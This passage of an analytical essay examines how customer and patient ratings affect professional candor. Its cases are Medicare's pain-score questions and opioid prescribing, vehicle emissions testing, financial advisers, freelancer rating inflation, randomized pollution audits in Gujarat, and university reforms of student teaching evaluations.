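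Doctors may also have overestimated how much money was at stake. In *Clinical perspectives on hospitals' role in the opioid epidemic*, a hospital doctor spoke as if a hospital would not get paid at all unless it controlled its patients' pain.

### Protests and removal

After Tefera and Lehrman's presentation in January 2016, an emergency physician with more than 40 years' experience wrote that Medicare was "right at the epicenter of this problem". In their published reply, Tefera and Lehrman said the agency knew of no empirical evidence that doctors gave inpatients opioids to improve scores, or that patients who received opioids gave better ratings.

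Diaz thought the effect was real but hard to see. He told KFF Health News that no doctor would openly admit to prescribing for the sake of a score, but that knowing about the ratings could lead to a "subconscious decision". Andrew Kolodny, who led a group campaigning for more cautious prescribing, argued that many doctors believed painkillers raised ratings, and that this belief would lead some of them to prescribe more, whether or not it was true.

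In April 2016, the American Hospital Association (2016) asked Medicare to suspend the pain questions from the payment formula but keep asking them and publishing the results. Medicare did roughly that, announcing in November that the pain score would not count toward payment from fiscal 2018, which began in October 2017. In the announcement, CMS (2016) said there was "no empirical evidence" that the questions influenced prescribing, and that it was removing them from the formula because of the financial pressure clinicians "may feel".

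Medicare then rewrote the questions, and from January 2018 it asked patients how often staff had talked with them about how much pain they had and about how to treat it. CMS's *Development of a New Communication About Pain Composite Measure* (2017) describes tests of these questions at 51 hospitals. CMS had also tried asking whether staff described possible side effects before giving pain medicine, and 76% of patients said they had. It dropped this question because the answers fitted poorly with answers to the other two. The statistical reason was sensible, but the dropped question was the one that most clearly rewarded candor.

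Critics objected that the new questions might still encourage prescribing. The worry had some basis, because hospitals with high scores on the old questions tended to do well on the new ones too (the correlations between how often pain was well controlled and the two new questions were 0.51 and 0.62). In October 2018, Congress passed the SUPPORT Act, an opioid law. From 2020 it barred questions about pain communication unless they took into account whether staff had told patients about the risks of opioids and about alternatives, according to HFMA's *HCAHPS Changes Coming in Opioid Bill* (2018). Medicare had already tested and dropped a similar question.

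Medicare deleted all three pain questions instead, starting with patients who left the hospital in October 2019. CMS again described this as a precaution in *National Implementation of the Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems* (2018).

### Whether more opioids raised scores

The best-known study is by Lee and colleagues (2017), who used insurance claims for more than 31,000 surgical patients at 47 Michigan hospitals. HealthExec's *Prescribing more opioids won’t affect HCAHPS scores* gives the period as 2012 to 2014, when the pain questions counted toward payment. The researchers compared each hospital's pain scores with the average amount of opioids its patients collected from pharmacies in the 30 days after discharge. In the fifth of hospitals that prescribed the least, 69.5% of patients said their pain was always well controlled, compared with 69.1% in the fifth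 that prescribed the most, according to AJMC, a managed care publication. Adjusting for patients' illnesses and earlier opioid use made no difference.

This is good evidence that surgeons in Michigan could have prescribed less without hurting their hospitals' scores, but weaker evidence about how refusing opioids affects scores. The lowest-prescribing hospitals gave patients the equivalent of up to about 47 oxycodone tablets (5 mg each), and the highest gave more than 62. A patient who goes home with 47 tablets has hardly been refused opioids, and AJMC cites another study in which surgical patients took only 28% of the pills they received. The survey also asked about pain during the hospital stay, while the study counted pills that patients took home.

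Mazurenko, Blackburn and colleagues (2019), in *Examining the association between inpatient opioid prescribing and patient satisfaction*, avoided both problems by comparing patients who received opioids in the hospital with patients who did not. They used records from 11 Midwestern hospitals from 2011 to 2016, and included only patients who had not had surgery and who said they had needed pain medicine. They matched patients who were similar in other recorded ways.

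| Answer | Received opioids | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Staff always did everything they could about pain | 75% | 75% |
| Pain always well controlled | 54% | 55% |
| Would definitely recommend the hospital | 71% | 69% |
| Rated the hospital 10 out of 10 | 46% | 47% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. With about 4,400 patients in each group, the margin of error is roughly two percentage points, so the study would probably have detected a gap large enough to matter much to a hospital. But doctors give opioids to people in worse pain, who would otherwise be less satisfied, and matching on hospital records may not fully correct for that. If it doesn't, opioids could have raised satisfaction even though the two groups gave similar ratings. Mazurenko and colleagues add that some earlier studies of surgical patients found no link, while others found lower satisfaction among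 patients who received opioids.

Outside hospitals, there is evidence of the link doctors suspected between opioids and satisfaction. The national survey behind the disputed findings about satisfaction and deaths included 19,566 adults with arthritis, joint pain or similar conditions between 2008 and 2014. About 13% of them received opioids in at least two six-month periods. After adjustment for health, pain and other differences, these patients had 32% higher odds than the others of being in the most satisfied quarter (margin of error 18% to 49%). If 25% of the other patients were in that quarter, about 31% of the opioid users would be.

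That result has the same weakness as the research on deaths, because it depends heavily on adjusting for how healthy people say they are. More than half of the opioid users called their physical health fair or poor, compared with a fifth of the others. Before the adjustment for health and pain, only users with five to nine prescriptions were significantly more satisfied than non-users. People who take opioids for years may also have left doctors who wouldn't prescribe them and stayed with one who would.

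Long-term users may care more about a particular drug than hospital patients do. Someone recovering from pneumonia wants the pain to stop, while someone with years of back pain often knows which pill he wants. In family practice, patients whose doctors refused them pain medication were noticeably less satisfied. Neither hospital study recorded whether patients had asked for an opioid, so the studies can compare patients who got more opioids with those who got less, but can't show how refusing a request affects a doctor's rating.

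### Whether payment changed what hospitals did

Liu, Gauri and Jindal (2020), in *The Role of Patient Satisfaction in Hospitals’ Medicare Reimbursements*, tested the payment program using difference-in-differences, as the Wellesley study of grading did. For example, if the pain score rose by 4 points at hospitals in the program and by 3 points at comparable hospitals outside it, the estimated effect of payment would be 1 point.

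The subtraction matters because scores were rising anyway. Nationally, the share of patients who said their pain was always well controlled rose from 67% in the results published in March 2008 to 71% in those published in December 2015, and the survey's other measures also improved.

Pain management was the only measure that improved in response to payment, according to the study's abstract in Marginal Revolution's *How well did Medicare pay-for-performance work?* This is suggestive because pain management was the measure doctors said they felt pressed to improve. If hospitals had also made rooms quieter or explained medicines better, those scores should have risen too.

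But the study measured satisfaction, not prescribing. To raise its pain score, a hospital could have had nurses ask about pain more often, bring the next dose on time or use more non-opioid drugs. If Mazurenko and colleagues are right that opioids made no difference to inpatients' answers, extra opioids can't explain the improvement. The improvement could also be luck. If payment had no effect on any of eight independent measures, there would still be about an 18% chance that at least one would show a significant improvement.

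Liu and colleagues worried more about removing pain from the payment formula than about the payments themselves. If pain was the only part of patients' experience that the payments improved, removing it could make the whole program less effective.

### What happened to ratings when hospitals cut opioids

Hospitals that limited opioid prescribing provide a more direct test of doctors' fears. *Assessment of Opioid Prescribing Practices Before and After Implementation* (Meisenberg, Grover and colleagues, 2018) describes a campaign that began in October 2016 at a health system in Annapolis, Maryland. Medical directors showed clinicians how their prescribing compared with their colleagues' and met them individually. The hospital also warned the public about opioids on local radio and television, in newspapers and on signs in the building.

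By April 2018, the average amount of opioids prescribed per visit had fallen by 58% across the system and by 49% in the emergency department. The share of emergency patients who rated their pain care 9 or 10 out of 10 rose from 52% to 61%, and the number who came back because of pain did not increase.

By contrast, satisfaction fell at Marion General, a hospital in Indiana, after its emergency room halved its rate of opioid prescriptions over 18 months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Pain management in ER may significantly impact patient satisfaction*, the emergency room dropped from the 58th to the 14th percentile among 1,100 that used the same satisfaction survey. Its medical director said that patients had spat on him and swung at him for refusing them drugs.

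Each report compares ratings before and after the cuts in a single place, so neither can show that the cuts changed the ratings. The two are also hard to compare, because the other report uses percentile ranks, which exaggerate small changes, and the Annapolis report does not. Still, the public campaign may explain some of the difference. A patient who has heard on the radio that opioids are dangerous may see a refusal as caution, and some Annapolis doctors reported that patients had thanked them for discussing alternatives. Clinicians there could also point to a department-wide standard, which makes a refusal less personal.

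Studies of surgery mostly involve smaller prescriptions, not refusals to prescribe. *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy* (Bloom, Manjunath and colleagues, 2021) describes a New York hospital that limited prescriptions to 20 tablets after keyhole hip surgery. The average prescription fell from the equivalent of 33 tablets to about 15. Patients' ratings of pain control barely changed, from 4.78 to 4.76 out of 5.

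However, only 25 of these patients had surgery after the limit. Based on the published figures, the margin of error on the change is about 0.2 points, so the true rating could have fallen by nearly a quarter of a point. That would be about 6 points on a scale from 0 to 100, enough to move a clinician down many places in a percentile ranking.

Patients who already take high doses for chronic pain have the most to lose when doctors prescribe less opioid medication. Healthcare Finance News reports a study that compared the satisfaction of patients whose doctors had cut such doses to the recommended level with that of patients whose doses stayed high. The results did not support doctors' fear that cutting doses would lower their ratings.

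Stable ratings don't prove that patients were comfortable. *Evaluation of Interventions to Reduce Opioid Prescribing for Patients Discharged* (Daoust, Paquet and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 63 studies of efforts to reduce emergency opioid prescribing. Of the 51 that tracked how many patients got opioids, 34 found a significant fall. The reviewers found no data on outcomes that matter to patients, such as pain relief. Unless hospitals ask, they won't know whether some of the patients who went home without opioids were in serious pain for days.

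### Prescribing after the removal

Nobody seems to have isolated the removal's effect on prescribing. A fall in opioid prescriptions after October 2017 would be weak evidence of that effect, because other new policies were introduced every year. *Changes in postoperative opioid prescribing across three diverse healthcare systems, 2010–2020* lists several, including federal prescribing guidelines in 2016, an appeal by the Surgeon General the same year and a series of state laws. New York, for example, limited first prescriptions for acute pain to a seven-day supply.

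The removal of pain scores from Medicare's hospital payment formula has no clear date. Medicare announced the change eleven months before it took effect, and payments in any year depend on surveys from an earlier period. The scores also stayed public, so hospitals still had a reputation to protect after the scores stopped affecting their payments.

A better study would compare hospitals in the payment program with small rural hospitals outside it that use the same survey. If the payments had encouraged prescribing, the gap between the two groups should have widened after 2012 and narrowed after the removal. Because so little money was involved, any effect might be too small to find.

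### Older causes of the crisis

The opioid crisis began long before pain scores affected hospitals' pay. Tefera and Lehrman mainly blame drug companies for persuading doctors that opioids were safe for chronic pain. In 1996 the American Pain Society began promoting pain as the "fifth vital sign", to be checked as routinely as blood pressure. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, introduced pain standards in 2001. *Perioperative Pain Management and Opioid Stewardship* describes these as well-intended but based partly on a mistaken view of how addictive opioids are.

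According to Meisenberg and colleagues, retail opioid prescribing started growing rapidly in the early 1990s and peaked in 2012, the year the pain questions entered the payment formula. Opioid deaths kept rising, from about 33,000 in 2015 to 42,000 in 2016, but by then street drugs such as heroin and fentanyl caused most of them. Many heroin users, though, had started with prescribed pills.

The payments therefore can't have caused the long rise in prescribing. Publishing the scores, which began in 2008, could have contributed to the last few years of the rise, and tying payments to them could have slowed the later decline. Many doctors felt pressure from the scores and some say they gave in to it, so it should be taken seriously. But the hospital studies found little evidence that opioids improved HCAHPS scores, and none of the research measures how many prescriptions doctors wrote because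 of the scores.

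## Field studies of inspectors, advisers and workers whom customers can reward

Medicare's pain questions put little money at stake. The pressure to please is stronger in businesses where a dissatisfied customer can take all future work elsewhere, such as vehicle inspection, financial advice and pollution auditing. The studies of these three fields concern the customer's power to leave or to pay and involve no satisfaction scores, though a study of freelancers who find work online does involve them.

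### Garages that fail a car lose its owner

New York State leaves vehicle emissions tests to licensed private garages. The state fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing their cars. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same facility the next year. Losing a customer matters to a garage because repairs bring in far more than tests do. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost an estimated $2,200 or more a year.

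Garages with more rivals nearby passed a larger share of cars. After adjustment for mileage, age, model and neighborhood, each additional facility within 0.2 miles was associated with a pass rate about 0.09 percentage points higher. Because only 7% of cars failed, that increase is equivalent to roughly one failure in 80 becoming a pass.

Nobody retested the cars, so the evidence of cheating is indirect. Mechanics could manipulate the test more easily on cars built before 2001, and extra rivals raised the pass rate for these cars but not newer ones. Extra rivals also made no difference for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. New garages, which have few regular customers, responded about four times as strongly to rivals as established garages.

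Bennett and colleagues also looked at facilities that test only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars, and so have no customers to lose. Pass rates at these facilities did not rise with the number of neighbors. The published estimates imply a fall of about 0.8 points per neighbor, although neighbors shouldn't affect these facilities at all. Crowded and quiet areas probably differ in some way the study didn't measure. Leniency is still the most likely explanation for the overall pattern, but the study was not an experiment.

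### Advisers who agree when it pays

Almost every driver wants to pass inspection, but investors bring both good and bad plans, so researchers can check whether an adviser goes along with both. For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained testers with different investment portfolios to financial advisers. Some testers were chasing investments that had recently earned high returns, a mistake that tends to benefit advisers. Others held either shares in a single company or index funds with very low fees, neither of which benefits advisers.

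The advisers failed to correct their clients' mistakes and often reinforced those that benefited the advisers, such as chasing returns. But they also pushed actively managed funds with higher fees on clients who already had a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio. An adviser who only wanted to please would have praised that portfolio. The study is therefore better evidence that advisers are motivated by fees than by a wish to please clients, though both motives often lead to the same advice.

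Candor can also serve a professional's own interests. The adviser who told the couple not to buy a holiday apartment may have been right, but if he earns fees on the funds he manages, he also had a reason to keep their savings out of property.

In a statement to Congress, Schoar suggested that honest advisers may struggle to compete, because less scrupulous ones can attract poorly informed clients with exaggerated claims. The freedom to leave an adviser does little to protect clients who can't tell which advisers are bad.

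### Why almost everyone has five stars

Clients who can't judge quality for themselves may rely on other people's ratings. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a large online platform where employers hire programmers, designers and other freelancers. The average rating rose from 3.74 out of 5 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of jobs rated five stars rose from 33% to 85%. Ratings also rose on four other platforms, including one for renting homes.

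The work might have improved, so the researchers also examined employers' private feedback. For a time, the platform asked employers in confidence whether they would hire the freelancer again. About 15% said "probably not" or "definitely not", yet fewer than 4% publicly gave three stars or less. Of those who said "definitely not", 28% publicly gave four stars or more. Almost nobody praised a freelancer in private and criticized the same person in public. The platform later switched to a private rating from 0 to 10. Over nine months, these private ratings fell, while public ratings for the same jobs rose slightly.

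Employers' written comments also suggest inflation. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. The researchers trained a program on early comments to predict the star rating from the text, then applied it to later ones. Comments became warmer, but the average predicted from them had reached only 4.25 stars by 2016, when the actual average was 4.86. By this measure, about two thirds of the rise was inflation. If employers also became more generous in their comments, the true share is larger.

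Fear of a bad rating in return can't explain this, because the platform reveals both sides' ratings at the same time. In March 2015, the platform began publishing freelancers' average private scores, but updated them only after five new ratings, so that freelancers couldn't work out who had given which score. A low score could now make it harder for a freelancer to find work. Private scores started rising immediately, while the tone of written comments changed little. Filippas and colleagues conclude that raters largely want to avoid harming the person they rate. They add that freelancers may also have started telling employers how much the private scores mattered.

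They argue that this kindness leads to more of it, because once most people have five stars, four stars look bad and raters become reluctant to give four. If a freelancer with 20 five-star ratings for jobs of equal value then gets one star, her average falls to 4.81. That would have been far above the platform's average in 2007 but slightly below it in 2016.

The paper's formal model has only two ratings, good and bad, and in it the process slows down by itself. After bad work, an employer gives an honest rating only if

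benefit of being honest > share of the freelancer's loss that the employer feels × pay the freelancer loses.

Suppose half of freelancers succeed at 80% of jobs and the other half at 20%, and that employers pay according to the chance of success they infer from the last rating. If all employers rate honestly, they infer a 68% chance from a good rating and 32% from a bad one, a difference of 36 points. If nearly all employers hide failures, they learn almost nothing from a good rating and infer a 50% chance. A bad rating still implies 32%, so the difference is only 18 points, which makes it easier for an employer to be honest. With a five-star scale, though, a middling score can become more damaging even as a perfect score becomes uninformative.

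The study didn't record what freelancers told their employers, so we can only guess how rating inflation affects candor. A designer who tells a client that his logo idea won't work may be fairly safe, because mild annoyance rarely lowers a rating any more. But a low rating from a furious client can now do her more harm, since almost all her competitors have perfect scores.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

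The studies of garages, advisers and freelancers show how customers' rewards can distort what people report, but none tests a remedy. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested one in a randomized experiment in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Factories there with high pollution potential must submit a yearly report by a certified auditor, who visits three times to measure pollutants in their wastewater and smoke. Each factory chooses its auditor and pays the fee. Auditors who file false reports can lose their certificates, but the state regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it hardly used them. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost around 40,000 rupees, but factories paid about 24,000 on average, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

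The researchers and the regulator randomly chose about half of 473 plants for a new system, which lasted two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

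The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some of these plants, without warning the auditors. The published estimates imply these approximate shares of readings within the legal limit:

| | Plants that chose their auditors | Plants under the new system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
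| According to the independent engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, auditors had tended to report readings just below the limit. For particles in smoke, 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. 59% of the engineers' readings were above the limit, but only 7% of the auditors' were.

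Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new system, so the improvement can't have come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Honest reports also led to cleaner factories. About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The size of this drop is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the drop shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit did not rise significantly. That fits the behavior of the regulator, which usually threatened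 to close plants or cut off their power when pollution was more than ten times the limit, but rarely when it was only slightly over.

Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each part of the package contributed. Auditors reported noticeably higher pollution as soon as accuracy affected their pay, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at once, so there was no comparison group. The effect of each part probably also depends on the others. For example, if factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with some spot checks.

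The new system did not end false reporting either. For particles in smoke, 39% of auditors' readings were still just inside the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'. The test also lasted only two years, and auditors might eventually start colluding with the people who check them.

### Applying the remedy to doctors and teachers

Factories don't complain about flattering reports, so the spot checks resemble the audits of uncontested decisions that Prendergast recommends in his theory of complaints. A hospital could similarly have other doctors review a random sample of prescriptions, including those that pleased the patient, and a university could have a second teacher mark a random sample of essays.

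But the engineers could measure the same pollutant again and expect a similar number, whereas two good doctors may disagree about whether a patient needs a scan. If a hospital pays doctors for agreeing with a reviewer, they may learn to guess what the reviewer thinks, as Prendergast's yes-men do with their boss. Independent checks of an AI assistant's answers could create the same problem when the right answer is a matter of judgment.

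The clients also have different interests. A factory can measure its own pollution, and it gains if its auditor hides that pollution from the regulator. A patient who talks his doctor into prescribing an antibiotic for a cold is left with a false belief about his own illness, and he may suffer the drug's side effects. He therefore has a reason to want candor that the factory lacks, and a good explanation might persuade him, while no explanation will make a factory welcome a report that could close it. However, a doctor who prescribes a doubtful antibiotic can tell herself that it might help, whereas an auditor who invents a reading knows that it is false.

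Taking away the client's choice would also do more harm in medicine than in auditing. The public loses little when a factory can't pick its auditor, but a patient assigned to a careless or unpleasant doctor needs to be able to leave. Assignment alone wouldn't be enough if ratings still affected pay or promotion. Students at the Air Force Academy and Bocconi couldn't choose their professors, yet their ratings were still a poor guide to lasting learning.

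## How universities have limited student evaluations in promotion decisions

Some universities still collect student ratings but give those ratings less weight in tenure and promotion decisions. They have mostly argued that ratings measure teaching poorly, or that students rate women and minority teachers unfairly. Pressure to grade leniently, the concern most relevant to candor, has seldom been the main reason.

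The right remedy depends on the reason. If students rated women 0.1 points too low, a university could add 0.1 to every woman's score, but teachers would still gain by giving higher grades. To reduce lenient grading, a university has to make high ratings less valuable to teachers or restrict the grades they can give.

### The Ryerson arbitration

Ryerson University in Toronto, now Toronto Metropolitan University, had argued with its faculty over student surveys since 2003. The dispute came up repeatedly in contract negotiations and led to a formal grievance in 2009 (Farr, 2018, *Arbitration decision on student evaluations of teaching applauded by faculty*). In June 2018, the arbitrator William Kaplan ruled largely in the faculty's favor.

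FAUW's *Ryerson Arbitration Decision Regarding Use of Student Evaluations of Teaching* (2018) reports that Kaplan accepted the evidence of two experts, Philip Stark and Richard Freishtat, that student evaluations can't be used to assess how effective a teacher is. Stark also co-wrote the French study in which male instructors had higher ratings. Kaplan called the evaluations "imperfect at best and downright biased and unreliable at worst". The University of Saskatchewan Faculty Association's *Arbitrator judges student evaluations inappropriate for tenure and promotion decisions* quotes his list of traits that skew them, including race, gender, accent, age and "attractiveness".

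Kaplan therefore ruled on the grounds that the evaluations were invalid and biased. Unions also argued that the surveys make instructors go easy on students (ESL in Canada, *Teaching evaluations require change*, 2018), but that argument had little visible influence on the outcome. Kaplan described the evidence of bias as largely uncontested, so he didn't have to choose between rival experts. The ruling is an important precedent for universities, but it adds no new evidence about ratings.

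Toronto Metropolitan University's *Arbitration award concerning Faculty Course Survey* (2018) lists what he ordered:

- Committees may not use survey results to measure teaching effectiveness for tenure or promotion.
- Letters replace the survey's numerical scale, and the question about whether the teacher was effective overall disappears.
- Reports give the response rate and how many students chose each answer.
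- Deans and committee members receive training about bias in the surveys.
- Teachers who don't yet have tenure go back to paper surveys, except in online courses, until the two sides agree on a replacement.

Kaplan allowed committees to keep using the surveys in tenure cases as evidence of students' experience, such as whether a teacher was available, covered the syllabus and gave timely feedback, although some accounts describe the decision as a ban. Committees were to judge effectiveness by colleagues' assessments and a teaching dossier, a file in which the teacher documents her work. The university also told committees to consider how students' expected grades might have affected their answers.

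Dropping averages helps a teacher who has angered one student with a candid grade. In a small class, that student's rating can make her average look poor, but a committee that sees every answer can tell that only one student was unhappy. The change helps less if a third of the class resents her grading, and it doesn't stop a student who is angry about a D from reporting that the teacher's feedback was poor.

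The ruling doesn't bind other arbitrators, though Mondaq's *Student evaluations in promotion and tenure* notes that they may find it persuasive. At Ryerson, the orders became part of the university's collective agreement with its faculty.

### New questions, peer review and the evidence on bias

In 2018, the University of Southern California stopped treating students' ratings as a measure of teaching quality in promotion decisions, mainly because of bias against women and minority faculty. It moved towards peer review, in which colleagues assess a teacher's classes and materials. Students continued to fill in surveys about their experience.

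In 2017, Ancell and Wu concluded from the University of Oregon's records that its student ratings were not a valid measure of teaching quality. The university replaced its numerical questionnaire in 2019. In the new survey, students say whether particular parts of a course, such as feedback and the clarity of assignments, helped them learn or need improvement. The university also adopted standards for reviewers, who consider whether teaching is professional, inclusive, engaged and informed by research.

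Written standards could help teachers whose methods work but annoy students, such as the instructors of Harvard's active-learning physics classes. A reviewer who asks whether teaching is informed by research can give them credit for those methods.

In September 2019, the American Sociological Association issued a statement against relying on student evaluations of teaching (SETs) in personnel decisions, and 17 other scholarly associations endorsed it. The Society of Architectural Historians' *SAH Signs ASA Statement on Student Evaluations of Teaching* (2019) reproduces the press release, which argues mainly that SETs are only weakly related to learning and are often biased against women and people of color. Marginal Revolution's *ASA Against Student Evaluations* (2019) quotes the statement's criticism of how universities handle the numbers, such as ignoring response rates and giving small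 differences too much weight. The association still recommended using student feedback as one part of a broader assessment.

The evidence of gender bias is less uniform than these reforms might suggest. Ancell and Wu describe an experiment by MacNell, Driscoll and Hunt in which a man and a woman each taught two sections of an online course, one under their own name and one under the other's. Students gave lower ratings when they believed the instructor was a woman. Because each instructor taught under both names, this is good evidence of bias, but fewer than 50 students took part.

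Findings from ordinary courses differ on whether women receive lower ratings than men. Hamermesh and Parker found that women's ratings were nearly half a standard deviation lower. Zabaleta found almost no difference, with women averaging 4.13 and men 4.10. Feldman reviewed the older research and reported that many studies found no gap and that most of the significant gaps favored women. Bias probably varies with the subject, the students and the questions, so a university can't remove it by adding the same number of points to every woman's score.

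Where bias exists, it may also make candor riskier. A lecturer whose ratings start half a standard deviation lower has less room to lose a few tenths of a point for grading strictly.

### Ohio requires universities to count the scores

While some universities were giving ratings less weight, Ohio set a minimum weight by law. Senate Bill 1, a broad higher education law that took effect on June 27, 2025, requires every state university to evaluate its full-time faculty each year. *Section 3345.452* of the Ohio Revised Code (2025) requires student evaluations to make up at least 25% of the teaching assessment.

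The 25% minimum applies only to the teaching part of the evaluation. If a professor spends 40% of her time on teaching and her university weights each area by time, students' ratings determine at least 10% of her overall evaluation. For a lecturer who only teaches, they determine at least 25%. These are annual reviews, not promotion decisions, but repeated poor reviews would probably hurt someone's chances of promotion.

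Universities have written the requirement into their own rules. The Ohio Administrative Code's *Annual faculty performance evaluation* (2026), which took effect in March 2026, repeats the 25% minimum. *Rule 3342-6-29*, also in the Code, sets the weight of student ratings at exactly 25%, the lowest share allowed. Youngstown State University's *Faculty annual performance evaluations* adds peer evaluations and an observation by the department chair.

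The law also requires universities to ask students in the survey whether the teacher creates "a classroom atmosphere free of political, racial, gender, and religious bias" (Ohio Revised Code, Section 3345.451, 2025). Students can use this question to report real mistreatment, but a student who dislikes an accurate account of evolution or slavery may also answer no.

According to *Ohio House passes Senate Bill 1* (2025), some professors who opposed the bill predicted before it passed that a separate provision would cause grade inflation. The provision makes universities respond to every complaint that a teacher has interfered with intellectual diversity, and the professors expected teachers to raise grades to keep students from complaining. Prendergast's model of complaints supports this, since a student with an undeserved A has no reason to complain. But the professors made their prediction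 before anyone could test it.

Ohio's faculty may also find it hard to follow the example of Ryerson's faculty, who won their case through a grievance under a collective agreement. As introduced, the Ohio bill prohibited collective bargaining over faculty evaluations, according to a summary by the teachers' union OEA (2025).

### Harvard limits grades and keeps the ratings

Harvard has dealt most directly with lenient grading. In October 2025, its dean of undergraduate education reported that As had risen from 24% of grades in 2005 to 40% in 2015 and 60% in 2025 (Claybaugh, 2025, *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College*). Her office surveyed faculty who direct degree programs or teach large introductory courses. About half said they could not give students the grades their work had earned, and the rest said they could do so only with difficulty. One faculty member described a "radical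 shift from providing critical feedback to providing emotional support".

Claybaugh attributed part of the pressure to student evaluations, known at Harvard as the Q. In 2008 the faculty voted to make them compulsory and put a university office in charge. Since then, she wrote, instructors without tenure have feared that low scores would harm their careers. The timing only partly supports this explanation, because grades rose slowly in the early 2010s and faster later in the decade. She also blamed competition for enrollments, students who dispute their grades, and the university's requests that faculty be considerate of struggling students.

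An analysis in the report found that grades predicted Q scores only slightly and workload didn't predict them at all, but faculty believed that both mattered a great deal. If the report was right, many of them were inflating grades to avoid a penalty that was much smaller than they thought.

Evidence for the penalty grew over the next few months. Claybaugh had urged faculty in September 2025 to give fewer As, and the share of As fell from 60.2% to 53.4% that fall, according to Fox News. In a January email quoted by ACTA (2026), a group for college trustees and alumni, she acknowledged that some instructors' Q scores had fallen but assured them that reviewers look at the scores "alongside difficulty scores and median grades". Harvard Magazine's *Faculty Postpone Vote on Grade Inflation Reforms* reports that in April she told a faculty meeting that harder graders' scores had "plummeted".

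Both findings could be true. The earlier analysis compared courses with different grades, and students may choose a course knowing it is strict. They are more likely to feel cheated when a course they expected to be generous gets tougher, as may have happened at Wellesley. But "plummeted" doesn't specify the size of the drop, which may have been severe for only a few instructors.

Faculty then considered two solutions. Annabel Kim, a professor of Romance languages, proposed abolishing Q scores and asking students only for written comments, which would let "everyone to grade as strictly as they wish". Her colleagues applauded. However, the plan before them, Harvard College's *A proposal for updating grading policies* (2026), left the evaluations alone, even though it acknowledged that they pressed junior faculty in particular to give higher grades. It proposed a cap on As instead:

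maximum number of As = 20% of students in the course + 4.

In May 2026, Harvard's faculty voted 458 to 201 to cap A grades starting in fall 2027, with a review after three years, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades*. Under the cap, a class of 10 can have six As and a class of 100 can have 24. Courses can opt out only by giving no letter grades.

The cap on A grades should make it easier to refuse a student an A, because a teacher can blame the rule and knows that her colleagues are under the same limit. If all teachers' ratings fall by a similar amount, no one's career should suffer much. But the cap does not restrict A-minuses, so a teacher who thinks an essay deserves a D can still give it an A-minus.

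The cap also affects some departments much more than others. In theater and dance courses, 91% of undergraduates got an A in the last academic year, according to The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to ‘Nudge'* (2026). Claybaugh has asked faculty to observe the cap as early as this fall, and some performance teachers are adding detailed grading criteria. Peter Simpson, who teaches physical theater, now gives more weight to written work, attendance and punctuality, because students can see why they lost marks. He worries about having to give his most creative student a B while someone who merely meets the criteria gets a higher grade. That student may learn less about her acting from a grade that is easy to defend than she did from the old, vaguer one.

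### Whether grading or teaching changed

Harvard's experience shows that grades can fall while student ratings still count. The share of As dropped by seven percentage points before the faculty had voted on any rule. But instructors knew that a mandatory cap might follow, and one semester can't show whether they would have kept giving fewer As. Princeton and Wellesley also limited high grades, and Claybaugh notes that faculty at both later voted to lift the limits.

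Teachers at Harvard also seem to be demanding more work. The Harvard Crimson's *More Work, Fewer Screens* (2026) analyzed about 130,000 student evaluations and found that reported work outside class rose by roughly 20% between fall 2023 and fall 2025 in courses offered both times. The share of written comments with a negative tone stayed at about one in ten, so students apparently accepted the extra work without much protest, though a college-wide average could hide a backlash against the strictest graders. Claybaugh's report can't have caused most of the increase, which came in fall 2024, a year before the report.

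Ryerson would be a better test of whether ratings inflate grades, since it changed how ratings could be used and did not cap grades. But Kaplan did not order anyone to compare Ryerson's later grades with those of similar universities, and only three full semesters passed before the pandemic. Grades at Harvard jumped in the year of remote teaching, and a similar jump at Ryerson could easily hide a small effect of the ruling. Ohio allows the opposite test, since its law requires universities to use student evaluations. The effect there may also be small, because many of the universities probably used evaluations before the law required it.

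### What students see and colleagues miss

Students have the best view of much of what happens in a course. They attend for a whole semester, while a colleague may visit once or twice, and they know whether the teacher answers email, returns work on time or humiliates people who ask questions. A teacher can prepare an excellent class for an announced visit and be careless the rest of the semester, and universities that stopped listening to students would lose one of the few ways to find that out.

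Peer review has its own biases. After the Ryerson ruling, the university advised committees to look for bias in colleagues' assessments too. A reviewer may share students' prejudices about accent or gender, dislike an unfamiliar teaching method, or favor a friend. She may also find it hard to be candid about someone who works down the hall and might review her next year. Freelancers' clients gave generous public ratings to people they would never meet again, so colleagues who expect to work together for decades may well be even more generous.

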